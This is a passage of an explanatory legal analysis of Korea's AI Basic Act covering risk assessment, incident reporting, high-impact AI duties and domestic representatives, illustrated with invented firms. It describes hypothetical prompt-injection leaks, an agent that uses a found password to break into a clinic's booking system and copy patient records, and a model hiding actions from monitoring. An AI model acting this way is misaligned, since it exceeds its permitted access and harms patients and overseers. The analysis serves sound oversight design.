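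After the firm takes measures to reduce a risk, it must repeat the assessment to confirm that they worked. Norae's team tries the hidden instructions another 1,000 times with the filter on, and the assistant never follows them. The head of product considers the problem solved, but the statistician disagrees.

When a test finds no failures in *n* attempts, a standard rule of thumb says with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 attempts that is 0.3 per cent. With 500 dangerous pages a day, the assistant could still leak files one and a half times a day:

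500 × 0.003 = 1.5

Norae would need about 45,000 attempts without a failure to be equally confident of no more than one leak a month. Even then, the estimate would hold only if attackers kept using the tricks the red team tried, and real attackers would study the filter and look for ways around it.

A repeat assessment can confirm that a measure is effective only if the firm has decided how effective it needs to be. Norae should set that figure before the test, because very few people will argue for another 44,000 attempts once the launch is two weeks away and the measure has succeeded in all of the first 1,000.

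### What the ministry receives, and when

According to Eichen, the developer's submission documents both the risk management programme and the incident response system. Norae's submission would presumably include the list of risks, the ratings, the measures taken and the results of the repeat tests.

Norae determined on 1 June that its model was covered, so its first filing is due by 1 September. The launch is on 15 July, so the ministry could receive the documents almost seven weeks after the public starts using the model. The ministry does not have to approve the filing before release in any of these accounts, so a safety officer at Norae cannot tell colleagues that the launch must wait for the government. The officer can point out that the firm will soon have to describe its unresolved risks to a regulator, and that doing so after the launch would be embarrassing.

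The firm must file again within one month if a modification increases the risk or the firm discovers new risks. Suppose that on 10 October Norae lets the assistant make payments. Hidden instructions could now cause users to lose money as well as privacy, so the firm should file again by 10 November. The assessors therefore have a reason to ask about product changes as they happen, since a quarterly review might come too late.

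The 2025 draft of the Safety Notice had the same two deadlines, three months after confirmation and one month after material changes or new risks, but it also required annual submissions after that, according to Baker Botts. The ministry released the draft notices on 17 September 2025, nine days after the draft Decree, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025).

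The two accounts word the one-month trigger slightly differently. One uses "material change", which could include a change that makes the model safer, while Eichen refers only to a modification that increases risk. Eichen's trigger may really be narrower, or the two lawyers may just be paraphrasing the same text. When in doubt, Norae could record why it believes a change did not increase risk, and get the assessors to agree.

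Eichen's 2026 account does not list annual filings, but that isn't enough to conclude that the ministry dropped them. The ministry did change other parts of the timetable. Baker Botts describes a report seven days after a serious incident, whereas the 2026 draft calls for a first report within 24 hours. BSA's August comments don't mention annual filings either, but this is weak evidence that the ministry dropped them, because the comments concentrate on incident deadlines and also omit the three-month and one-month filings.

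It is therefore unconfirmed whether the annual filing is still required. A developer should plan for one, since a firm that already updates its assessments every quarter will have most of the material, and finding out late that the filing is required would be far worse than preparing for it unnecessarily.

### Which steps are binding

Eichen writes "must" for almost every step, but also describes the ministry's guidance as interpretive and not legally binding. The Korean verbs are a better guide to what is mandatory. In BSA's Korean account of Article 32, the operator "must submit" ("제출해야 합니다") its results. Under the draft Safety Notice, a firm "may exclude" ("제외할 수 있다") computation that did not improve a model.

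Guidelines can use wording that falls in between. In its December comments, BSA quotes the 2025 draft guideline on high-impact AI, which says AI-using operators should make an effort to update their list of risks continuously ("지속적으로 갱신하기 위해 노력해야 함"). Eichen's summary of the final guidance gives the same item as a plain instruction to update the list. The ministry may have strengthened the wording in the final version, but it's at least as likely that the English summary left out "make an effort". The "must" in Eichen's account of the Safety Guideline could also stand for softer Korean wording, so "should" is the safer reading.

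Eichen also does not always distinguish the Decree from the guidelines. The Decree probably does not contain the organisational details, because Article 32(3) delegates the method of compliance to a notice. This table therefore lists the most likely sources.

| Step | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks over the lifecycle | Act | Must |
| Submit the results to the minister | Act | Must |
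| Conditions that bring a model within Article 32 | Decree | Binding |
| Definition of risk | Draft Safety Notice | Binding if adopted |
| Use research, past incidents and red-team tests | Safety Guideline | Should |
| Weigh the five assessment factors | Safety Guideline | Should |
| Use independent assessors from several disciplines | Safety Guideline | Should |
| Keep written assessments and update them quarterly | Safety Guideline | Should |
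| Rank risks, escalate approval and repeat the assessment | Safety Guideline | Should |
| File within three months, and within one month of new or increased risk | Safety Guideline; also the 2025 draft Safety Notice | Should; must if an adopted notice includes it |
| File every year | 2025 draft Safety Notice | Unconfirmed |

The "should" rows still matter somewhat. The Act obliges Norae to assess risk, and if the ministry asks how it did so, the easiest answer is that it followed the guideline. A firm that assigned the assessment to its marketing department would have to explain why that was as good as the guideline's approach.

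Provisions can also move between layers. According to BSA, the 2025 draft of the Safety Notice included the conditions on state-of-the-art technology and on broad and serious risk. Those conditions are now in the Decree. The ministry could move independent assessment from the guideline into the final notice, which would make it much harder for a firm to ignore.

### What the firm decides for itself

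Norae has to decide how much risk is acceptable. None of the accounts of the rules contains a maximum number of leaked files or a failure rate above which a model is too dangerous. One developer could set its limit at one leak a month and another at one a day, and both could say they had identified, assessed and reduced the risk.

The firm also decides where each risk level begins and who must approve it, though escalating approval implies that more senior people should deal with more serious risks. Norae could give the head of risk approval power that nobody can override, or it could let the chief executive approve everything above "low" after hearing the head of risk's opinion.

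The firm also mostly decides whether an unresolved risk blocks release. The duty to reduce risk is binding, so a developer that found a severe danger and did nothing would clearly be in trouble. But Norae could cut the leaks from ten a day to five and truthfully report that it had reduced the risk. Eichen describes no rule that the repeat assessment must succeed, or even take place, before launch.

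Norae can close this gap with its own rule that no model goes on sale until every risk rated high has passed its repeat assessment. The rule should also bar anyone outside the assessment group from changing a rating. If the board adopts it in writing, the 15 July launch will depend on the assessors' findings. Without it, the head of product can read the same findings, promise a better filter by October and still launch on time.

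## What must happen inside the firm after a safety incident?

The other half of the Article 32 duty is to have a system for noticing and dealing with safety incidents, which matters most once Norae's assistant is on the market. According to Eichen, the ministry's January guidance recommends written criteria, continuous monitoring, a dedicated team, procedures and training for staff, and three reports to the ministry by set deadlines. Like the guideline's steps for assessing risk, these measures are not binding, but the draft Safety Notice would make the same three reporting deadlines binding.

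### Deciding what counts as an incident

Under the draft notice, a safety incident happens when a malfunction or similar cause makes a risk to life, bodily safety or basic rights materialize, or seriously harms public safety. Only harm to public safety has to be serious. On a literal reading, one wrong drug dose that makes one person ill would be an incident. Eichen describes incidents as events with a "significant impact", which would leave out minor cases.

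The cause is also open to argument. If a user tricks Norae's model into writing malware, the model has arguably done what it was asked, so it may not have malfunctioned. The Korean text in BSA's comments uses "장애 등", meaning "malfunction and the like", which allows for other causes. Eichen's examples of incidents include harmful or illegal outputs, so the guidance at least seems to cover the malware. His other examples are unintended exposure of personal information, major malfunctions, loss of control, and physical or social harm from what the AI produces.

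Under the 2026 draft, Norae could not avoid reporting an incident by showing that nobody foresaw it. The September 2025 draft limited "risk" to technically foreseeable cases, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, but the 2026 definition has no such limit.

Norae has to turn this into criteria that an on-call engineer can apply without calling a lawyer. It might count any unauthorized login as an incident, along with any leak of health records, even one person's. It might count a wrong drug dose only if somebody took it.

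Whoever writes these criteria has a good deal of power over what the firm reports. If a product manager set the reporting threshold for a data leak at 10,000 people, the response team could follow its procedures perfectly and never report a smaller leak. The ministry's definition would still apply, but the firm might never check events against it.

### Monitoring and the response team

The monitoring should pick up early warning signs as well as incidents. Suppose Norae's software normally blocks about 40 attempts a week by the assistant to reach private computers, and in the last week of October it blocks 300. Nobody has been harmed and there is nothing to report, but someone should find out why the number rose.

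This works only if Norae has written down where the assistant may go and what it may do there. On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven other legislators proposed a bill that would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance, 안 reported. The bill would also require them to manage the security risks of connecting agents to outside systems.

According to Eichen, the response team should include people from several disciplines, be independent of the firm's business interests and be able to call on outside experts. The guidance seems to allow engineers a larger role in this team than in risk assessment, where it explicitly requires the group to be independent of the development team. That makes sense, because someone on the response team must be able to read the logs and shut systems down. But an engineer who built the failing feature may be slow to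 blame it, so the team's leader should come from outside the development team.

Everyone involved in the system's lifecycle should be trained in the procedures, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards. Customer-support staff may be overlooked, but they could be the first people at Norae to hear of an incident. The guideline also covers escalation inside the firm. Norae could simply let any employee call the head of the response team without asking a manager first.

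### An assistant that leaves its permitted environment

Suppose the draft notice's deadlines are in force. Norae lets its assistant visit public web pages and run programs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of Norae's computers. At 2.10 a.m. on Saturday 7 November, the assistant is looking for an early appointment with a skin specialist. It finds a staff password in the code of a clinic's website, logs in to the booking system and copies the records of 1,200 patients to search for cancellations. Norae's monitoring software raises an alarm.

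The engineer on duty sees the alarm at 2.40. The three reporting deadlines don't cover how quickly Norae must stop the assistant, but whether to stop it is the most urgent decision of the night, since other users' assistants may be doing the same thing. If only the head of product can switch off a feature, the engineer must wake and persuade her first. Norae would do better to let the engineer switch off the assistant's ability to run programs for all users at once, and to make the head of product argue for turning it back on. In its 2025 drafts, the ministry expected operators to stop or roll back a problematic release when necessary, according to Baker Botts. That is a reason to give someone the power to do it, though the firm can apparently choose who.

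The firm must file its first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. At 2.40 a.m. on Saturday 7 November, the engineer suspects a break-in, though it could be a false alarm. By 9 a.m. the logs make a break-in very likely, and at 3 p.m. the clinic confirms that the records are real. Depending on which of these counts as awareness, the report is due at 2.40 a.m., 9 a.m. or 3 p.m. on Sunday. The head of the response team works to the earliest deadline and files at 1 a.m. on Sunday.

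She can do this only if she has the logs and the authority to file. If the report needs signatures from the general counsel, the head of communications and the chief executive, Norae could miss the deadline because one of them can't be reached. The draft does not say who must sign, but a 24-hour deadline that can fall on a weekend is a good practical reason to let one person report to the ministry without permission and tell the chief executive at the same time.

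Norae then has seven days from the first report, until 15 November, to report its first measures. It has switched off the feature that runs programs, warned the clinic and secured the copied records as evidence. By Tuesday the head of product wants the feature back because customers are cancelling. The draft requires the firm to report what it did but doesn't require any particular measure, so Norae could turn the feature back on and report that. The head of the response team has some leverage because she writes the report and would have to describe that decision to the ministry. But she could keep the feature off against the head of product's wishes only if the firm's own rules gave her that power.

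The last report is due on 23 November, 15 days after the first. The second deadline also runs from the first report, so Norae has only eight days between the two deadlines. The last report must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, what the firm has done since (including removing any remaining risk), and a plan to prevent a repeat.

To find the cause, the team builds a copy of the clinic's website and gives the assistant the same task 2,000 times. The assistant uses the password in eight runs (0.4 per cent). The team finds a likely cause in the training records. The model earned rewards for finishing tasks, and almost nothing in its training discouraged it from using passwords it happened to find. The team needs those records and several engineers for most of two weeks. If the head of development can refuse to provide them because the next release is behind schedule, the report will probably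 be vague about the cause.

The chief executive or another executive who controls the budget has to commit to the retraining in the plan. Within days, engineers can block the assistant from using any password its user didn't supply, but retraining the model would take two months and a lot of computing time, which the head of the response team can't promise on her own. Once the ministry has the executive's commitment in writing, the firm will find it harder to drop the retraining quietly in January.

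The incident has also revealed a new risk, so under the guidance Norae owes the ministry an updated risk filing by 7 December.

### BSA's objections

The August comments of BSA (2026), a lobby group, raise several of these difficulties. BSA complains that firms can't tell which events they must report, and predicts that they will report too many. Staff would spend time on paperwork, and the ministry would have to look for real dangers among trivial notices. BSA is not entirely consistent, since it says that reportable incidents must clearly be severe but also warns that firms might have to report a merely inaccurate answer. Still, if its lawyers can read the definition both ways, an engineer on a night shift will struggle to apply it.

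BSA proposes listing specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury and property damage above a certain amount. That would be much easier to apply, but it could exclude Norae's incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the clinic may have lost little money. A regulator should surely hear about an AI agent that broke into a medical system and took 1,200 people's records. A better list would also include unauthorised access to other people's systems and leaks of sensitive data.

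BSA also objects that the draft doesn't say whether a firm becomes aware when it first suspects an incident, when it reasonably believes one has happened or when it confirms it. The criticism is fair, as Norae's three possible deadlines show. But BSA wants the duty to start only at confirmation, which would reward slow investigations. A firm that assigned one junior engineer to review the logs could take three weeks to confirm what it had strongly suspected on the first morning. Reasonable belief would be a better trigger because it would spare Norae from reporting every alarm without letting it wait for certainty.

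The draft also doesn't specify which firm must report when one company's model runs inside another's product. BSA points out that a developer may not learn of an incident unless the company using its model tells it, and argues that no one should be responsible for failing to report what they couldn't reasonably have known. Since the 24 hours start when a firm becomes aware of the incident, a developer that didn't know would not be late. The bigger danger is that each company assumes the other has reported. Norae's contracts could require business customers to tell it about a suspected incident within a few hours.

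BSA warns that firms will assess fewer risks to avoid filing reports. This is another reason to set a clearer severity threshold, which would reduce that temptation.

BSA says 15 days is too short for a final report because the firm must find the cause, measure the harm, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a repeat. It proposes replacing the fixed deadline with "as soon as practicable". Norae's case partly supports this, since the firm could block the passwords in time but not retrain the model. But without a fixed date, the investigation would compete with product launches for the same engineers. The ministry could keep the 15-day deadline for what the firm knows by then and set a later one for the rest.

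BSA also wants firms to be able to meet the requirements on remaining risk and prevention through their existing cybersecurity incident procedures, such as those based on the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. Much of that would work well, including night shifts and rules for preserving evidence. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), argues that conventional incident response is increasingly inadequate for AI that acts autonomously. A security team usually looks for an outsider breaking into the firm's computers. At Norae, the intruder was the firm's own model, using a valid password. Changing the password would protect the clinic, but the model would be just as likely to use the next one it found.

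### Why a regulator would want to know early

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that incident reports, among other purposes, give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns and make clear that the provider is accountable. For example, if three firms each report one similar odd login, the regulator can warn other firms.

OpenAI's report to Australia about an agent's intrusion on a government website shows a weakness of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI told the government in September, but the government later judged that it had not received enough information, according to 김. The government now plans to include compulsory incident reports in new legislation. It also argued that it needs to find out early about agents that act outside their instructions so it can respond quickly.

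Fast reporting also helps the people affected. The clinic can change its password on Saturday morning and patients can watch for fraud, but neither can do much if they learn of the break-in two weeks later. An early report takes staff away from the emergency, as BSA says, but it should take them little time if the ministry accepts a short first notice covering what happened, when, and what the firm has switched off. Requiring a long form on the first night would be much harder to justify.

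### How the deadlines compare with those abroad

BSA calls the 24-hour deadline out of step with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier models. The EU comparison is weaker than it looks because the 15-day deadline BSA cites comes from Article 73 of the EU Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those for hiring and credit scoring. These systems resemble Korea's high-impact AI more than the large models under Article 32 of the Korean Act. The EU has also postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, as 이 (2026) notes in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's newspaper column.

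Article 55 of the EU Act, which applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, is the better comparison. It requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. New York's RAISE Act, which BSA leaves out, takes effect in 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to 김 (2026), in *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*.

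| Rule | AI covered | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, draft Safety Notice | High-performance AI under Article 32 | 24 hours after awareness |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers' frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
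| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days if someone may have died; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Korea's draft would still have the shortest general deadline in this group. California also uses 24 hours, but only for emergencies.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. According to BSA's summary of California's law, Norae would probably not have to report the clinic break-in under that law, because its loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. Norae might have to report it in the EU, where serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. That category is hardly more precise than Korea's, although BSA presents the foreign definitions as highly specific.

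California's definition is wider in one important respect because it includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Under Korea's draft, a risk must materialise or public safety must suffer serious harm. If Norae caught its model hiding its actions from the monitoring software before it had harmed anyone, the draft might not require the firm to report it within 24 hours, although its response team would probably find it more alarming than the break-in at the clinic.

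## What must firms organise internally when their AI is used in sensitive fields?

Article 32 probably covers no Korean developer for now, but Articles 33 to 35 have no compute threshold. They cover high-impact AI, a category that depends more on what the AI is used for than on its size. A developer that sells a model for screening job applicants can have these duties even if training the model took only 2 per cent of the Article 32 threshold, and so can a start-up with a simple scoring program. For most Korean firms, these articles are therefore more likely than Article 32 to affect who oversees AI and with what powers.

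### Which AI counts as high-impact

A firm has to determine whether the rules for sensitive fields apply to its AI before it offers the product. Eichen describes a two-step test in the ministry's guidance. The firm first checks whether its AI works in a field that the Act lists: energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan screening, transport, decisions by public bodies, the assessment of pupils up to secondary school, or biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests. The Decree can add others.

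If the AI is used in one of these fields, the firm then judges how seriously it could affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. The criteria differ by field. For decisions about individuals, they include whether the decision greatly changes a person's rights and whether the person could recover from the harm. In hiring, for example, a program that rejects applicants clearly affects people, while one that only sorts applications by date hardly affects anyone.

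The ministry revised its guideline on the test on 29 January 2026, a week after releasing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. Some boundaries are still unclear. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who spoke at the November seminar, asked whether the entry on hiring and loan screening also covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring, 김 reports. Kang did not want all of these classed as high-impact, but wanted firms to be able to predict which would be.

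In many fields, whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends largely on human review. The system generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the substance of its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the person merely approves its recommendations. For example, a recruiter who has eight hours to review 600 AI-scored applications can spend only 48 seconds on each, and so will mostly follow the scores even if company policy leaves the final decision to the recruiter. With 40 applications, the recruiter would have 12 minutes for each and could disagree with the AI for good reasons.

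This gives firms a reason to grant reviewers real power over individual decisions. But it also lets firms avoid the other duties, because Article 34 applies only to high-impact services. A company could end up with careful recruiters but nobody who checks thousands of decisions for patterns, such as a bias against older applicants, even though each rejection may look reasonable by itself.

Kang also wanted clearer criteria for cases where an employee consults an AI score before deciding, because someone must then work out how much the score influenced the decision. A firm that relies on human review should at least record how often its reviewers depart from the score. Human review may not change a medical device's status, which depends on its classification under the Digital Medical Products Act.

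A firm that can't decide may ask the ministry for confirmation. The procedure appears in the draft Decree, which the ministry quotes in its 2026 guideline on impact assessments. The firm submits a description of the product, a summary of the training data and material showing how the system works in practice. The ministry has 30 days to reply and can extend this once by up to 30 days. A firm that disagrees has 10 days to ask for a second review, which involves an expert committee and takes up to 30 more days.

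The whole process could therefore last 100 days. A safety officer who thinks colleagues have misclassified a product could suggest asking the ministry, but would need to do so more than three months before launch to be sure of a final answer by then. Article 33 doesn't require the firm to wait for that answer. According to Eichen, the ministry's answer doesn't bind the courts.

### The five duties

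A notice details the five Article 34 duties, but it has less force than the one planned under Article 32. Under Article 34(2), the minister can only recommend ("권고") that firms follow the notice, although it uses "must" ("하여야 한다") throughout.

The ministry explains the notice in its non-binding guideline for operators of high-impact AI. The guideline includes a long worked example about AI-Career, an invented company's hiring system that reads applications, analyses video interviews and decides who passes.

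**Risk management.** The firm must find, analyse and treat risks throughout the system's life. AI-Career's main risk is discrimination against a group. The company scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and adds the two scores, and a total of 5 or 6 counts as low risk. Large-scale structural discrimination scores 5 for severity, and a problem with no record of occurring scores 1 for likelihood. The company could therefore rate structural discrimination in a new product as low risk, with a total of 6, until a case was recorded. Men make up 65 per cent of the people in the training data, so there is good reason to check for discrimination early.

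As far as is technically feasible, the firm must be able to explain the AI's result and the main criteria behind it, and give an overview of the training data. The ministry suggests explaining individual decisions when they affect people's rights, and describing the system in general terms for minor outputs. At AI-Career, the customer service team receives the request for an explanation, and the operations team checks whether bad lighting or noise affected the interview. The company then sends an explanation that includes the sentences and video segments that influenced the result.

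**User protection** includes lawful data collection, secure design and testing before launch, and monitoring, complaint handling and compensation afterwards. But the users of a hiring service are arguably the employers who buy it, while applicants are "affected persons" ("영향받는 자"), a separate category in the Act. The ministry wants firms to consider affected people when users are not at risk themselves, but concedes that this goes beyond the Act's meaning. Article 3(2) does give affected people a right to ask for an explanation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

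For **human oversight**, the developer sets criteria for when people should step in and builds a way to stop the system immediately. The AI-using operator needs staff with the power and the tools to pause, restart or disable it. Existing staff can do this job as long as the firm has clearly defined their authority to intervene and when they should use it, according to the guideline's FAQ. They have real power over a running system, but not over the decision to launch one.

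AI-Career is a poor model for this duty. Its "automatic stop" ("자동 중단") applies to results that keep exceeding the bias limit, but as described it only sends the user a request to review them.

Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service warned at the November seminar that checking an AI agent's work after it has finished may be too late, while approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Jeong proposes deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval.

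Firms must keep written evidence of these measures for five years. The ministry's template collects this evidence in a "safety and trust document" ("안전신뢰문서"), with spaces for an author, a reviewer and an approver to sign. A firm can refer to its existing files instead of repeating their contents. A safety officer could record an unresolved risk in the document, and the approver would then have signed something that mentions it.

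### Who oversees the risks

The notice makes a risk management organisation part of the plan. Under the operator guideline, a firm can set up a team or appoint individuals, who may also have other jobs. The firm should try to include people with technical, legal and ethical expertise. It should also define their responsibilities and powers, and separate them from AI planning and development. Developers and AI-using operators have the same organisational duties.

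The guideline is inconsistent about independence. The main text calls for separation from development and as much organisational and functional independence as possible, while the FAQ only recommends independence ("권장된다"). The softer version may be the only realistic one for a company of 12 people, since the person who understands the model best probably built it, but that reasoning does not apply to a large bank. Another passage calls for operators above "a certain size" to use an independent internal body or outside verification, but gives no figure.

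The separation is also narrower than in the Safety Guideline, under which risk assessors should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Here the text lists only planning and development, so a head of sales could apparently run the oversight team, which would defeat the stated purpose of preventing conflicts of interest.

The ministry compares AI risk staff with chief privacy officers. Article 31(6) of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act protects privacy officers' independence, but Article 34 of the AI Basic Act contains no similar protection for AI risk staff. An AI risk officer under pressure would have to cite a guideline that partly contradicts itself.

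The ministry also gives examples of how some foreign companies organise this work. It says Microsoft's Responsible AI Office reviews each feature before release, IBM's projects need approval from an ethics board, and OpenAI's Preparedness team checks models before release and reports to the chief executive and the board. The ministry doesn't ask Korean firms to copy these arrangements.

The company behind AI-Career has a more modest arrangement, a risk management committee that includes executives and outside experts and gives final approval to risk policy. The committee meets twice a year, but the company updates its product every quarter, so the committee can't examine each update shortly before release. Updates need approval, but it is unclear from the example who gives it.

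The chief executive chairs the committee, which helps because a chief executive can stop any release. But the chief executive also answers for sales, and committee members who are employees will find it hard to disagree. The blank template in the same guideline makes a chief risk officer the chair instead, which seems better for independence if the officer can go to the board.

The division of daily work is a bigger problem. In the example, a model developer on the research team is responsible for finding and analysing risks during development and for dealing with bias, while a separate quality team runs tests. Yet the company ticks "yes" on the ministry's checklist to confirm that its risk staff are independent. A real firm could copy this arrangement and reasonably believe the ministry approved of it.

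The publication rules are firmer because they are in the Decree. Article 27 requires an operator to publish its risk policy and organisational structure, the main points of its explanation plan, its user protection plan, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI. It may leave out trade secrets. The operator can publish this information on its website or in a notice at its office or workplace, though few job applicants would see a notice there. Eichen mentions only websites.

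Publishing a firm's organisational structure could do more for internal oversight than the advice on independence. A firm can't publish a structure it doesn't have, and if it quietly dissolves its risk team, a rejected applicant or a journalist could notice that the published version is wrong. However, a firm may publish its structure accurately and still have a weak risk team.

The named person will receive complaints whether or not they can do anything about the system, so anyone offered the role should first get written authority to stop it. The AI-Career example leaves open whether the published name would be that of the chief executive or of the employee who runs the service each day.

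### A Korean model in a hiring service

Suppose Haneul, an invented Korean developer, trains a model to score job applications. Dari, an invented recruitment company, builds the model into a hiring service and sells it to employers. Haneul is the developer and Dari is the AI-using operator. The table combines the Decree with the division of work that the ministry and Eichen describe.

| Duty | Haneul | Dari | Can Dari rely on Haneul's measures? |
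|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Deal with risks from design, data and training, and give Dari the records | Deal with risks in actual hiring, using complaints and incidents | Yes |
| Explanation | Document how the model works, its limits and its training data | Explain results and publish how to ask | Yes |
| User protection | Collect data lawfully, design safely and test | Test in real hiring, limit uses, handle complaints and compensation | Yes |
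| Human oversight | Build warnings and an emergency stop, and train Dari's staff | Keep staff who can pause or disable the service | No |
| Documents | Keep for five years | Keep for five years | No, though the two can write them together |

In May, Dari learns from complaints that the service gives low scores to people who took several years off work. Dari can pause the scoring, but to find the cause it needs to know how Haneul chose and labelled the training data. The Decree allows Dari to ask for this information and requires Haneul to make an effort to cooperate. The ministry also lets developers decide how much of their training data summary to pass on. Dari's risk team would be in a much stronger position if the contract already promised access.

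If Haneul has carried out the measures on risk management, explanation or user protection, and Dari hasn't significantly changed what the system does, the Decree treats Dari as having carried them out too. Eichen thinks Dari must still adapt Haneul's measures and deal with risks specific to its own service. The Decree's wording seems more generous, but the two are consistent if Dari gets credit only for what Haneul actually did. For example, Haneul may have tested the scores for bias, but it can't have tested how Dari's customers use them.

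It's less clear whether Dari needs its own risk team. The risk management plan includes the organisation, so Dari could argue that Haneul's team satisfies the duty for both companies. That would be a bad outcome because nobody at Haneul can delay a release at Dari. Dari would still need its own person to oversee the AI and would have to publish that person's name.

Dari loses the shortcut if it significantly changes the system's function. Suppose an employer wants to use the scores to choose which current staff to lay off. Haneul probably never foresaw or tested this use, so if Dari agrees to it, Dari will likely become a developer as well and owe both sets of duties.

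The same happens if Haneul supplies a general-purpose language model and Dari designs the scoring. Under the operator guideline, a firm that turns a general model into a high-impact system becomes its developer. Under the impact assessment guideline, however, a similar firm that builds a pupil-assessment product on another company's model is classed as an AI-using operator. A firm can be both, so Dari should assume it has both sets of duties.

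Haneul would apparently have no Article 34 duties for its general model, although it knows far more than Dari about how the model was trained. A Korean developer may therefore be able to avoid the duties in both Article 32 and Article 34 by selling general models below the compute threshold and leaving the sensitive uses to its customers. The organisational duties would then fall on the customers' staff, who may have little influence over the model.

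### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a firm only to make an effort ("노력하여야 한다") to assess how its high-impact AI affects people's basic rights before it offers the product. The firm can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. Under the draft Decree, the assessment covers the people and rights at stake, the likely social and economic effects, and how people use the AI. It also includes the measures and methods behind the results, and the firm's plans to prevent or repair harm and make any improvements.

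The ministry recommends that assessors first use documents and interviews with developers and operators to establish how the system works, without yet judging its effects on rights. They then write scenarios, including unlikely ones, and decide which are realistic. At Dari, one scenario might be that the model isn't given an applicant's sex but lowers scores for career breaks, which women take more often. That would put the right to equality at stake, and probably free choice of occupation.

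In the interviews, a safety team can question engineers before launch. But the firm only has to try to do an assessment, so a manager who is short of time can easily drop it. The best incentive to finish one is commercial, because public bodies such as city governments must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. The sales team may therefore support the assessment, though it will presumably want a favourable result.

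Firms can reuse evidence from other assessments, such as the EU's fundamental rights assessment. According to DLA Piper, the amendments to the Act strengthened protection for vulnerable groups in Korea's assessment.

### AI that a firm builds for its own use

Only AI operators have these duties. A lender that screens loans with its own AI might argue that it is not an AI operator because it "provides" loans, not AI. If that argument held, the lender would not have to appoint anyone to oversee the AI or publish that person's name. Kang, who raised this reading in November, called it out of step with reality, 김 reports.

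The wording helps the lender, since the operator guideline describes an AI service as one that lets people use AI, and a loan applicant is only trying to borrow money. But the Act names loan screening as a high-impact use, and lenders do that screening. Excluding the systems they build themselves would defeat much of the purpose of naming it.

According to Eichen, the ministry's guidance also excludes internal use for experiments, testing or reference. This exclusion would be unnecessary if all internal use were already outside the Act. A lender might still try to claim the exclusion by saying that its loan officers only refer to the score.

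The lender's reading would also give banks that want to avoid scrutiny a reason to build their own screening systems. If a bank bought its system, the vendor would at least have to manage the risks and keep records, but nobody would have to do so if the bank built an identical system itself.

김 reports no answer from the ministry. The closest thing is a note in the ministry's impact assessment guideline, which predates the final Decree. Under that note, a firm that provides a service based on its own AI model is both a developer and an AI-using operator. A loan is a service, so a lender's safety team could cite the note to colleagues who think the Act doesn't apply to them. Those colleagues could reply that the note accompanies an example about pupil-assessment software, where the AI is the product the customer buys.

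## What does the domestic representative do, and does it change who decides on safety?

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market (Article 4), but a foreign developer may have no office in Korea for the ministry to contact. Article 36 therefore requires larger foreign AI operators to appoint a domestic representative, a person or company in Korea that deals with the ministry for them.

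### Which foreign firms need one

The duty applies to AI operators without an address or business office in Korea. A guide by a Korean lawyer, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists four triggers in Article 29 of the Decree. Any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
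- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

Foreign firms convert their revenue into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a currency movement can trigger the duty. AI revenue of $7 million is 9.8 billion won at 1,400 won to the dollar, but 10.15 billion at 1,450.

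In December 2025, BSA asked the ministry to count only revenue from users in Korea. The final triggers, as 이 lists them, limit the user count to Korea but not the revenue. A foreign carmaker with large worldwide sales and a chatbot that few Koreans use could need a representative. BSA is right that worldwide revenue is a poor measure of a firm's effect on Korea, though a firm with that much revenue can easily afford to appoint a representative.

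The triggers also miss small firms in sensitive fields. A foreign start-up might sell hiring software that scores 50,000 Korean applicants a year and earn only 6 billion won. It would have the duties for high-impact AI but wouldn't need a representative. The fourth trigger would cover it only after the ministry had ordered it to change something and fined it for refusing, and the ministry would have to do both without a contact in Korea. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* describes this trigger as covering "AI deployers", which would exclude foreign developers, but neither 이 nor the International Trade Administration mentions that limit.

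### What the representative does

이 says the Act limits the representative to three tasks:

1. Submit the operator's Article 32 results to the ministry.
2. Ask the ministry to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact.
3. Support the operator's Article 34 measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the related documents are accurate and up to date.

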